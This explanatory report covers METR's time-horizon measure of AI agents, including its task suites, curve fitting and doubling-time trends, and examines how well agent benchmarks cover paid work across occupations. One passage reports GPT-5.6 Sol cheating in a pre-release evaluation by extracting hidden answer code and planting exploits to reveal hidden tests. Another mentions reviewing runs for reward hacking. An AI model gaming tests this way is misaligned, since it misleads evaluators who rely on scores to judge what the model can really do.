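# How well software and research-engineering task suites represent economically valuable work

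## How software task suites produce a time horizon

Developers and outside evaluators measure AI systems' abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line and can take many steps towards a goal. Benchmark scores are usually percentages, which cannot be compared across different sets of tasks. In March 2025 Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, proposed a common unit, the time that skilled people need for the same task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the human completion time at which a fitted curve gives an agent a 50% chance of success. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about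 every seven months since 2019.

The tasks behind this result come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whereas most paid work is in other fields. Using the result to judge how soon AI systems could do other work requires separate assumptions about how long the horizon is in that work at a given date and how fast it grows, as measured by the doubling time. An agent could have a horizon of hours in programming and of minutes in another field while both horizons double at the same pace.

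An error in the growth rate of the time horizon changes forecasts far more than an error in its level. Kwa and colleagues illustrated this with o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. At one doubling every 218 days, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, they would get there 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, they would get there 4.8 years later.

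### The tasks

The original METR suite held 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 of them, ranging in length from one minute to 30 hours. They cover cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and some general reasoning, and an agent can solve them all by typing into a command line. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research-engineering problems, each of which takes a human expert about eight hours. In one, the solver receives a small language model with a scrambled embedding table (the part that turns pieces of text into numbers) and has to recover as much of the model's performance as possible.

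METR wrote the third set, Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), for the 2025 paper. It contains 66 single steps in a software developer's work that each take a person one to 30 seconds. The researchers needed it because early models failed the longer tasks. GPT-3, for example, scored zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. Even GPT-2, released in 2019, succeeded 40% of the time on SWAA, so METR could extend the series back six years.

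Five examples from Kwa and colleagues give an idea of the range:

- 3 seconds: pick out the shell script (a file of commands for the operating system) from four file names.
- 1 minute: look up a simple fact on Wikipedia.
- 9 minutes: find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation.
- 56 minutes: write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from example files.
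- 8 hours: make a program that tests trading strategies on past data run 30 times faster, by writing custom code for graphics processors, without losing any of its functions.

The researchers think a ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step in a real software project. The shortest tasks that could stand alone as economically relevant projects take about an hour.

Each task consists of written instructions, any starting files it needs, and a program that scores the result. METR designs the tasks to be self-contained and well specified so that a program can score the results and a person and an agent start from the same information.

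### Timing people, then running agents

METR places a task on the time scale by timing people as they do it. For HCAST and RE-Bench, it paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens, and on HCAST they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own employees timed the SWAA steps. The paper drew on more than 800 of these human baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench and in 236 of 249 on SWAA.

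The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary mean. RE-Bench tasks are instead all assigned a length of eight hours, and the pass mark for each is the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on it. The researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks themselves because they had no usable baseline. METR explains on its web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it expects its times to be longer than an expert would need at work, because the people it hired knew much less about each task than someone who does equivalent work every day.

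METR then connects a model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and relays its commands and their results. It tunes this setup on separate practice tasks, then runs each agent six times on each task in the suite (eight times in the original paper). Reviewers check the runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score by a trick without doing the task. Each run counts as a pass or a fail, and for tasks with graded scores, the researchers set a threshold that represents human performance. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of several sizes, so METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n.

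### The curve and its two horizons

For each agent METR now has a list of tasks, each with a human time t and a record of passes and fails. It fits a logistic curve through them:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task of length t, and the fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The length slope, β, measures how steeply success falls as tasks take people longer. If β were near zero, the agent would do about as well on long tasks as on short ones, and h would mean very little.

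The meaning of β depends on the base of the logarithm, which Kwa and colleagues do not specify. METR's follow-up study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), shows that the base is 2. It reports that a β of 0.25 corresponds to a change in the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a factor of 1.28 each time the task length doubles. That factor equals e^0.25, as expected with base 2, whereas natural logarithms would give 1.19. Each doubling of human time therefore divides the odds of success by e^β.

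The average β on the METR suite is roughly 0.6, which makes the factor about 1.8. For an agent with that slope and a 120-minute horizon, an eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the curve gives σ(−1.2), or a 23% chance of success. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter, which gives σ(1.2), or 77%. Because the decline is gradual, the agent would fail about one 30-minute task in four but complete some tasks that take a person a full working day.

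METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance of success. The odds of success at that length are four to one, so β · log₂(h/t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. With β at 0.6, log₂(h/t) is 2.3 and h/t is almost exactly 5, so the agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which agrees with this calculation. Their result also confirms that the logarithm is base 2, since a natural logarithm would have produced a ratio of about ten.

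The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so the two are not independent measurements. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, pointed out in a later note for METR that a curve with only two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately. If a model improves on the hardest tasks, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall. The paper found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days, but these results support the trend less strongly than two independent measurements would.

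Kwa and colleagues are also more confident in the slope of the trend line than in any one model's horizon, because tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard they are for models. A suite that happened to contain easy tasks would raise every model's horizon but change the slope little.

### Where the series stands

The paper covers models from GPT-2, with a time horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with 110 minutes. The estimated doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026 METR released a larger version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

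The long-run doubling time on the new suite was 196 days, the same as METR's latest estimate on the old suite, which included newer models. For models before 2023, METR carried over the old estimates. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 on the old one, and for models since 2024 it was 89 days, compared with 109. The two sets of models mostly overlapped, so the difference came largely from the tasks. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower, while the estimate for GPT-5 was 55% higher, which made the line between them steeper. METR's explanation was that the added tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

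A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, compared with about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days, so forecasts depend heavily on which doubling time is extrapolated. The recent trend now depends most on long tasks, which have the weakest human data. METR had measured baselines for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Kwa relayed a concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in those estimates would distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

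| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Added May 2026 | at least 16 hours | – | METR |

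The first three rows show values from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how its fit applied regularisation, a penalty that restrains the fitted numbers. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page based on METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 4.9 hours.

The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because the suite is running out of tasks that the best models fail, and fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explained that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so little remained that could put an upper bound on its horizon. He concluded that the acceleration of early 2026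 might be real or might be a statistical artefact. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, took a firmer view in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She did not take the figure of 12 hours literally, but it made her January forecast, a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, seem much too conservative to her.

On 8 May 2026 METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The entry is best read as a lower bound, and it is not reliable evidence about the doubling time.

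A different obstacle appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite before the model's release. The result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with its standard ReAct agent set-up. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

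As of early October the update log still ended with the May entry. The newest addition, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), posted on 20 November 2026, presents evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR has added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks requiring judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

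### What a horizon does not mean

The hours on METR's chart measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster. METR has repeatedly corrected misreadings of the chart, the most common being that the horizon is how long an agent can work on its own.

An agent with a two-hour horizon can have very different success rates on individual two-hour tasks, rather than a 50% chance on each. METR examined an agent built on GPT-5, whose horizon it estimated at the time to be about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

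METR also does not count a task as long just because it contains many short ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because many people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. First, the human completion times used to measure the horizon are closer to those of a new hire or freelance contractor than to those of an experienced employee. Second, the tasks come mainly from three technical fields, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Third, most jobs involve other people and have measures of success that a program cannot score.

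Kwa added that a horizon of X hours does not mean a manager can delegate all tasks shorter than X. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly where mistakes are costly and hard to detect, and the METR suite is far too small to measure horizons at 99%. He estimated that this would take about 300 highly diverse, nearly error-free tasks at each length. Doubling the horizon does not double automated work either, because even if an agent needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complex and take more human labour to fix.

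Kwa was most cautious about horizons of months or years. Most projects of that length involve collaboration, and the suite he was describing has no tasks that involve several exchanges with a person. It is therefore undefined whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works for three years without feedback.

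## What representing economic work means, and which work benchmarks cover

METR's suite might be a fair sample of what software developers do but a very poor sample of all paid work. Judging how representative it is therefore requires stating the population of work, which means deciding what work to include, whether to count it in tasks, hours or dollars of pay, and how much weight to give each part.

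Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, notes that remote-work tasks make up roughly 35% of tasks in the US economy by some measures, and that software tasks make up a smaller share. A suite could therefore represent remote work perfectly and still leave out about two-thirds of all tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), an official count of US employment and pay by occupation, is also incomplete. It covers wage and salary employees but omits the self-employed, household workers and most of agriculture.

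Specialists in educational measurement have a similar principle called validity. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI benchmarks in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*. Following the psychologist Samuel Messick, they treat validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, rather than of the test itself. For example, the same result can be good evidence that an agent fixes bugs but poor evidence that it could run a project.

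### Five kinds of match

Coverage is the share of occupations, work areas or skills that at least one task in a set involves. Researchers often measure it with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. O*NET groups those tasks into 2,087 detailed, 332 intermediate and 41 broad work activities (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026, *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*).

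One task is enough to cover a category, so coverage can look high even when each category has few tasks. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, models scored 0.93 on the 13 tasks for one office-support occupation, but those tasks covered only one of the six intermediate activities relevant to the job. More tasks do not necessarily cover more activities. For another occupation, 130 tasks covered two of nine.

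Weighting determines how much each area of work counts towards the total. Let s_d be an agent's success rate in area d, and w_d that area's share of the population of work. The agent's success rate over the whole population is the sum of w_d · s_d. If a benchmark draws a share b_d of its tasks from area d, the agent's success rate on the benchmark is the sum of b_d · s_d. The two totals generally differ unless the shares match or the agent does equally well in every area.

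An occupation's weight depends on whether it is based on employment or total wages. Management occupations had 7.2% of US employment in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). Multiplying employment by mean pay gives them about 15% of all wages. Computer and mathematical occupations had 3.4% of employment and about 6% of wages. The tasks within a job also need weights, since some take far more time than others. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes Anthropic's measure of AI use, which weights each O*NET task by its estimated share of working time.

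An individual task is realistic when its materials, conditions and standard of completion match those of the same work on the job. Kwa and colleagues built METR's suite partly because existing benchmarks often consisted of artificial tasks rather than economically valuable ones.

Hua and colleagues propose that developers of work benchmarks record which activity a task stands for, under what conditions the agent works, what the work must leave for the next person, and which part of that the score covers. In all three benchmarks they examined, the score covered less than the work required. One task in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, requires a script that uploads a file of user records to cloud storage. Its six tests check only that the script runs and that a non-empty file ends up in the expected location, not that the uploaded records match the originals. The researchers audited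 all 25 public tasks in the same category and found 13 in which a solution could change data it should have preserved and still pass every test.

A suite's results can match those on a wider population of work in level or in growth rate. They match in level if an agent's horizon on the suite is close to its horizon on that work at the same date, and in growth rate if the two horizons double in the same time. A suite with poor coverage, distorted weights and artificial tasks could still match in growth rate, provided its horizon stays a constant multiple of the horizon on the wider population. A large random sample of real tasks, scored as employers would judge the work, should match in both respects. No such sample exists, so people extrapolate from suites in a few fields to the whole economy.

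### The argument from doubling horizons to automated work

Inferring "AI will do most valuable work" from "horizons double on the suite" requires seven premises. Brackets show the kind of match each premise depends on.

1. The 50% time horizon on the METR suite has doubled every few months. (None, since this is a measurement on the suite itself.)
2. It will go on doubling at that rate until it reaches weeks or months. (None, since this is an extrapolation in time.)
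3. An agent's horizon on the suite is close to its horizon on real work in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. (Realism.)
4. In other fields, too, agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so a horizon exists there, and it is shorter than the suite's by a known factor. (Level.)
5. Horizons in those fields double about as fast as on the suite. (Growth rate.)
6. The fields for which the level and growth rate are known make up most economic work, by employment or by wages. (Coverage and weighting.)
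7. An agent with a long enough horizon in a field would do that field's work at an acceptable cost and error rate. (Realism in part, but also reliability and the ability to work with other people.)

The conclusion fails if any of these premises is false, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for another. A suite with tasks from every occupation would help with coverage but would not establish the growth rate. Evidence that two fields have the same doubling time would not show how much of the economy they make up.

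The level of a time horizon is uncertain even within software. In an analysis of its own modelling choices published in March 2026, METR identified the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the fitting. A horizon measured in one domain may also be a poor guide to others. Epoch AI points out that measuring horizons on chess would have led to absurd predictions about AI systems in the 1990s. For modern systems, chess implies horizons of decades, which Epoch AI considers probably false, though nobody has data on how people perform at chess over such periods.

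Some benchmarks may also have no time horizon. SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, and the price of a job should rise with the hours it takes. But OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success rate. In his note for METR, Kwa cites this result as a case where time horizons do not apply, and says he does not know why.

### Turning a gap in level into a delay

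Suppose that the horizon in some field is 64 times shorter than in software, a number invented for illustration. Since 64 is 2⁶, the field needs six doublings to reach the horizon that software has today. If horizons in both fields double every four months, this takes 24 months, and the field stays 24 months behind for as long as both rates hold. For a gap g and a shared doubling time D, the rule is:

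delay = D · log₂ g

As with the o1 forecasts above, an error in the level matters less than an error in the growth rate. If the gap were 128-fold rather than 64-fold, the delay would be 28 months instead of 24. But METR's range of doubling times for software (89 to 196 days) puts the delay for a 64-fold gap between about 18 and 39 months.

A difference between the two doubling times has a much larger effect. Let software double every D₁ months and the other field every D₂ months. After t months, the gap is:

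gap(t) = g · 2^(t/D₁ − t/D₂)

In the table, software starts at 16 hours and the other field at 15 minutes, again a 64-fold gap. The software figure doubles every four months throughout.

| Months from now | Software | Other field, doubling every 4 months | Other field, doubling every 8 months | Gap in the slower case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 64 |
| 8 | 64 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 128 |
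| 16 | 256 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour | 256 |
| 24 | 1,024 hours | 16 hours | 2 hours | 512 |

In 24 months software doubles six times and the slower field three times, so the gap grows from 64-fold to 512-fold. The delay also grows. The slower field takes 48 months to reach the 16 hours that software has now. Software takes 24 months to reach 1,024 hours and the slower field takes 96, a delay of 72 months. A field that doubled every three months would catch up with software, but closing a 64-fold gap would take it six years.

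Someone who knows the gap at one date but not the growth in the other field cannot tell whether the delay is fixed at two years or getting longer.

### How Wang and colleagues mapped benchmarks to jobs

Coverage and weighting are easier to check than growth, because they require only task descriptions and labour statistics. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., March 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the 1,016 occupations in O*NET. To be included, a benchmark had to require the system to act step by step in an interactive environment, such as a web browser or a desktop, and at least some of its tasks had to correspond to real work. The collection includes SWE-bench, in which agents resolve reported problems in software projects, as well as benchmarks of web browsing, office software, scientific computing and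 household chores. It does not include HCAST, RE-Bench or SWAA, the three sources of METR's suite, so the paper's results apply to that suite only through similar coding benchmarks.

The researchers built two classification trees from O*NET. The domain tree divides work into 23 job families, such as legal or management occupations. These families contain 743 occupations and 5,806 task descriptions that involve computer use. The skill tree has four general categories (information input, mental processes, interacting with others and work output), which divide into nine groups and then into O*NET's 41 broad work activities.

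They then weighted both trees, using employment and median pay from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for job families. For skills, they multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by O*NET's rating of how important the activity is in that job. They caution that the result approximates a skill's relative importance and is not a count of the workers who use it.

Labelling all 72,342 tasks would have been expensive, so the researchers drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five and stopped when new batches added almost no new categories. Most benchmarks contributed 300 tasks or fewer, and the final sample had 10,288. For each sampled task, they gave GPT-5 the instructions and a flattened version of the tree and asked it to list every branch that applied. One task, to review how a company had categorised its expenses, could match office support as well as business and financial operations.

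GPT-5 found a valid place for 91.2% of the sampled tasks in the domain tree and 95.5% in the skill tree. Two human annotators reviewed 90 examples, and the paper gives agreement rates of 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. The appendix describes a different check, in which three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with the model on 92% of domains and 93% of skills. Wang and colleagues do not reconcile the two accounts. To test the sampling, they shuffled the order of the sampled tasks 500 times and found that the stopping point and the coverage barely changed.

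### What they found

The 43 benchmarks together cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 work activities (85.4%). SWE-bench covers three job families and seven activities. GDPval, an OpenAI suite built from occupations, has the broadest coverage of any single benchmark, with 11 families and 24 activities from only 220 tasks.

Tasks are spread very unevenly across the covered areas. Wang and colleagues count 19,179 examples across the job families, which must include repeated matches of the same task, since the sample is about half that size. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, 8,622 of these (45%) fall in computer and mathematical occupations, 3,186 in office and administrative support, and 676 in management.

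The paper contrasts this with a 7.6% share of employment, and the researchers write on their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, that 92.4% of employment lies elsewhere. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a share of 3.4%, less than half the paper's figure, in May 2024, the year of the paper's data, and again in May 2025. The number of workers, about 5.2 million, is not in dispute, so the difference probably comes from the total used. The Bureau counts about 155 million employees, but 5.2 million is 7.6% of about 68 million. Wang and colleagues may have divided by digital employment alone, but they do not explain the figure. Using the official share makes the imbalance they describe larger.

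Management, architecture and engineering, and legal work stand out in the study because they are highly digital but have few benchmark tasks. The table compares the study's figures with the Bureau's for May 2025. Wage shares are based on employment multiplied by mean pay.

| Job family | Digital share of tasks | Share of benchmark matches | Share of employment | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
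| Computer and mathematical | – | 45% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Office and administrative support | – | 17% | 11.4% | – |
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 7.2% | 14.9% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 0.8% | – |

The entry for management is doubtful because the paper's text gives 1.4%, but 676 matches out of 19,179 would be 3.5%. On either figure, management's share of matches is less than half its share of employment and less than a quarter of its share of wages. Office work's share of matches is about one and a half times its share of employment.

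Weights like these can distort an average score considerably. An agent that succeeds on 80% of computer and mathematical tasks and 20% of all other tasks would average 47% with the benchmarks' weights, but 22% with employment weights and 23% with wage weights.

The skill results are similarly lopsided, with most of the effort going to two activities, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers". The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, which reproduces the study's charts, gives 6,840 examples for working with computers and none for guiding and motivating subordinates or developing teams. Wang and colleagues report that the two activities account for less than 5% of employment, but the shares they give, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%.

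That comparison is weaker than it looks. Nearly every job involves getting information, so 3.1% cannot be the share of workers who do it. The figure makes sense only as a share of a total that the researchers spread over 41 activities, which average 2.4% each. The benchmarks do concentrate on two activities, and their lack of management skills is a significant omission, but neither of those two activities is unusually rare in the labour market.

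Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, because benchmark developers prefer domains in which they can easily write instructions and verify results. The researchers also acknowledge that programming skill may speed up other kinds of work, since people in many fields use software. Counting tasks cannot show how far progress in software carries over to those fields.

The study also gives a rough idea of how realistic the tasks are. About 27% require only one skill, and 32.6% require four or more. Most match more than one job family, but only 8.5% match more than three. Wang and colleagues found that automatically generated benchmarks tended to contain simplified fragments of work, while tasks written by people, as in GDPval, drew on more domains and skills.

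### How far the mapping can be trusted

Counting tasks weights each benchmark by its size, which reflects how easily its developers could produce tasks. ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop together hold 49,104 of the 72,342 tasks, or 68%. Sampling reduces this problem, since the same three benchmarks supply only 14% of the labelled tasks. The sample still depends on which benchmarks the researchers collected, because most of the large ones contribute about 300 tasks regardless of their importance. Adding five legal benchmarks to the collection, for example, would raise the share of legal work.

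The collection also excludes benchmarks that ask for a single answer rather than a series of actions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many fields that look neglected already have strong coverage of small subtasks in such benchmarks, so their results describe only the testing of agents. They advise caution about the results for physical work because they found only two suitable benchmarks.

Language models did nearly all of the labelling, which may have inflated the share of programming. If each task counts at most once per job family, 8,622 matches would mean that about 84% of the 10,288 sampled tasks received the computer and mathematical label. Yet the eight benchmarks that consist mainly of software and machine learning engineering make up 25% of the sample, or about a third with the scientific-computing benchmarks included. GPT-5 seems to have given the label to many tasks about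 other subjects, perhaps because an agent does them on a computer. The human checks might not reveal this, since the annotators judged the model's labels instead of choosing their own. The remaining disagreements were concentrated in two benchmarks, one of which, ColBench, is the largest contributor to the sample.

The figures for digital work rest on weaker evidence. The researchers had a Claude model classify each O*NET task as either digital or physical, with no third choice. Talking to a client or settling a dispute between colleagues is not obviously either. Management consists largely of such tasks, so its 88% figure may mean only that the work is not manual. The human checks in the paper covered the matching of benchmark tasks, not these labels.

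Coverage also depends heavily on the mapping rules. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorted 452 public benchmarks into the same 41 work activities and found that they covered only 24. The other 17 were physical or managerial. Wang and colleagues covered 35 with a tenth as many benchmarks, but they allowed each task to match several activities, and many of O*NET's categories do not specify whether the work is digital or physical. Even a covered category can be poorly represented. The financial-services mapping credits 21 benchmarks to "Assisting and Caring for Others", several of them versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In Wang and colleagues' study, nine freelance projects from the Remote Labor Index cover five job families, while all of SWE-bench covers three. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both draw on paid work but give sharply different results for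 how well AI systems perform, so broad coverage does not determine the measured level of performance.

The study comes closest to measuring a level in its analysis of recorded agent runs. Wang and colleagues divided the runs into workflow steps and used the number of steps as a measure of complexity. Opening a particular menu on a dictionary website is a level 1 task, and implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm is a level 14 task. They define an agent's autonomy as the highest level at which its success rate exceeds a chosen threshold. Success rates fell sharply as complexity rose, even in software engineering. Agents did better on self-contained reasoning and production than on finding information or coordinating with others. Outside computer, business and office work, few tasks went beyond level 6, so the data could not show how agents perform on more complex work in those fields.

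These runs come from different benchmarks, agents and models, and Wang and colleagues do not arrange them by release date. The runs therefore allow a rough comparison of levels across fields, but they do not provide a doubling time for any field.

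## How tasks are selected for the suites

Wang and colleagues suspected that benchmark developers choose tasks that are easy to write and check. METR's choices are easier to examine than most because it published its criteria, payments and quality checks for the tasks it commissioned. According to its *Desiderata*, a list of criteria for outside authors, METR wanted to measure an agent's general ability "to do things in the world and achieve goals". It did not set out to sample the economy. If an agent succeeded at most of the tasks, it should seem quite likely to pose a catastrophic risk, and if it made almost no progress, it should seem very unlikely to. METR therefore wanted tasks in software engineering, hacking, machine learning research, improving AI models after training, and a mixed category that included research for phishing emails.

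In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), Rein, the lead author of HCAST, gave three reasons for the focus on software: it is among the fields where METR most fears harm, AI developers concentrate on it, and a program can check code far more easily than it can judge a summary or a short story. Rein agreed that, because of the developers' focus, results on the suite overestimate what AI systems can do in other fields. He thought that if the training methods behind the progress in software are general, developers could apply them to other work fairly easily, but he called this an open question.

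### From proposal to suite

METR's *Bounty*, a public call for tasks that predates March 2024, offered $20 for an idea (as a 10% chance of $200) and $200 for a detailed specification. For a working task, it offered three times the estimated cost of paying a person to do it. A task that would take ten hours for an engineer paid $100 an hour would earn its author $3,000, and METR might add 50% if the task tested an ability that its collection lacked.

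According to METR's *Specification*, a task specification describes the environment, the steps and likely bottlenecks, the scoring method, and the time and cost for a person to complete the task. The task's author then writes the instructions, supplies the files and usually programs the scoring. Someone else then tries the task. METR's *Quality Assurance* requires this tester to know the field, have no inside information and work with the same resources as an agent. The trial should reveal missing files, ambiguous instructions and loopholes that would let an agent cheat.

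METR allowed a lighter check for tasks that take too long to test in full. The tester reads the instructions, explores the environment, outlines an approach, works through the task with hints or partial solutions, and estimates how long the whole task would take. The longest tasks could therefore enter the suite with the least testing, and measurements of the best models now depend on those tasks.

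After the trial, METR looked for people to supply baselines. The first version of Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that each task had been completed by a person at least once. Many of these completions did not count as baselines because METR staff did them or they followed a different method.

HCAST has 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses METR's data. Only 97 of these tasks were in the original suite. Most of the others were added in January 2026, after passing METR's quality checks. METR has since closed its bounty programme to new submissions indefinitely.

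The payment rule may also have affected the estimates of task length. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor recalls that both the task's author and its tester earned more when the tester reported more hours. No baseline attempt at the contributor's task succeeded, so METR had to rely mainly on those hours. The contributor reported them honestly but worried that others might not. If a tester exaggerated, the task's estimated length would be too long, and any agent that solved it would get too long a time horizon.

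### What the criteria leave out

A selection criterion favours agents if it removes tasks that agents would fail more often than other tasks that take people equally long. Removing such tasks lengthens the measured time horizon. METR has not published success rates for the tasks it rejected, so the last column below is a judgement based on the kinds of task involved.

| Criterion | Examples of what it removes | Removal favours |
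|---|---|---|
| Solvable by writing code or other text | Work that needs vision, a mouse or physical action | Agents |
| No human participants | Persuading someone who plays the victim of a crime | Agents, probably |
| Automatic scoring | Creating a video game that people can play | Agents |
| Same conditions on every run | Work that depends on a changing online service | Agents |
| Safe, and unlikely to trigger a refusal | Attacking a live website | Agents |
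| Cheap to run on one machine | Training a large language model from scratch | Unclear |
| Tested by a person | Projects that last weeks or months | Unclear |
| No published solution | Well-known security contests | People |
| Practical difficulty | Mathematics Olympiad papers | People |

METR states that tasks should play to the strengths of AI agents. This is reasonable for assessing danger, since an agent that fails only because it cannot read a screen might become dangerous once someone fixes that problem. But it seriously biases estimates of how much paid work AI systems can do, because most office jobs involve reading screens and dealing with people. METR also rejected persuasion tasks because they are hard to score objectively, even though it considered persuasion relevant to several of its threat models.

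Requiring automatic scoring also changes the kind of work being tested. METR suggests replacing the video game with a payment-processing system that has to pass automated tests. Unlike the game, that system doesn't require the developer to judge what other people will enjoy.

Running time has a less obvious effect on selection. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) describes a task he wrote for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The agent had to install Windows XP inside an emulated computer without any clicking, and the installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes. The task ran too long to be included in the official set. A developer who wants many people to run a benchmark will leave out tasks that involve a lot of waiting, regardless of how well agents would do on them.

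Two of the criteria put agents at a disadvantage. METR preferred a hard bug from someone's personal project to an Olympiad paper, because agents might pass the paper without being much use at work. It also wanted much of the difficulty to come from mundane problems such as a broken Python installation, untidy data or unhelpful search results. HCAST partly reflects these preferences, since its tasks were meant to be realistic and solvable by people with a few years' experience, not as hard as possible.

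METR also wanted the tasks to have different bottlenecks and to be spread fairly evenly in difficulty, so that gains would be gradual enough to extrapolate. If every task depended on web browsing, a small improvement in browsing could cause a sudden jump in the results. This choice is sensible for measurement, but it makes the trend smoother than it would be on work whose tasks share a bottleneck. If most tasks in an office job depend on using a browser, AI performance in that job could stay low for years and then rise abruptly.

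### Choosing tasks that models will soon solve

Kwa wrote in his note for METR that his team, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. The team tries to make tasks equally fair to people and models, but he accepts that choosing tasks this way could still introduce a selection bias.

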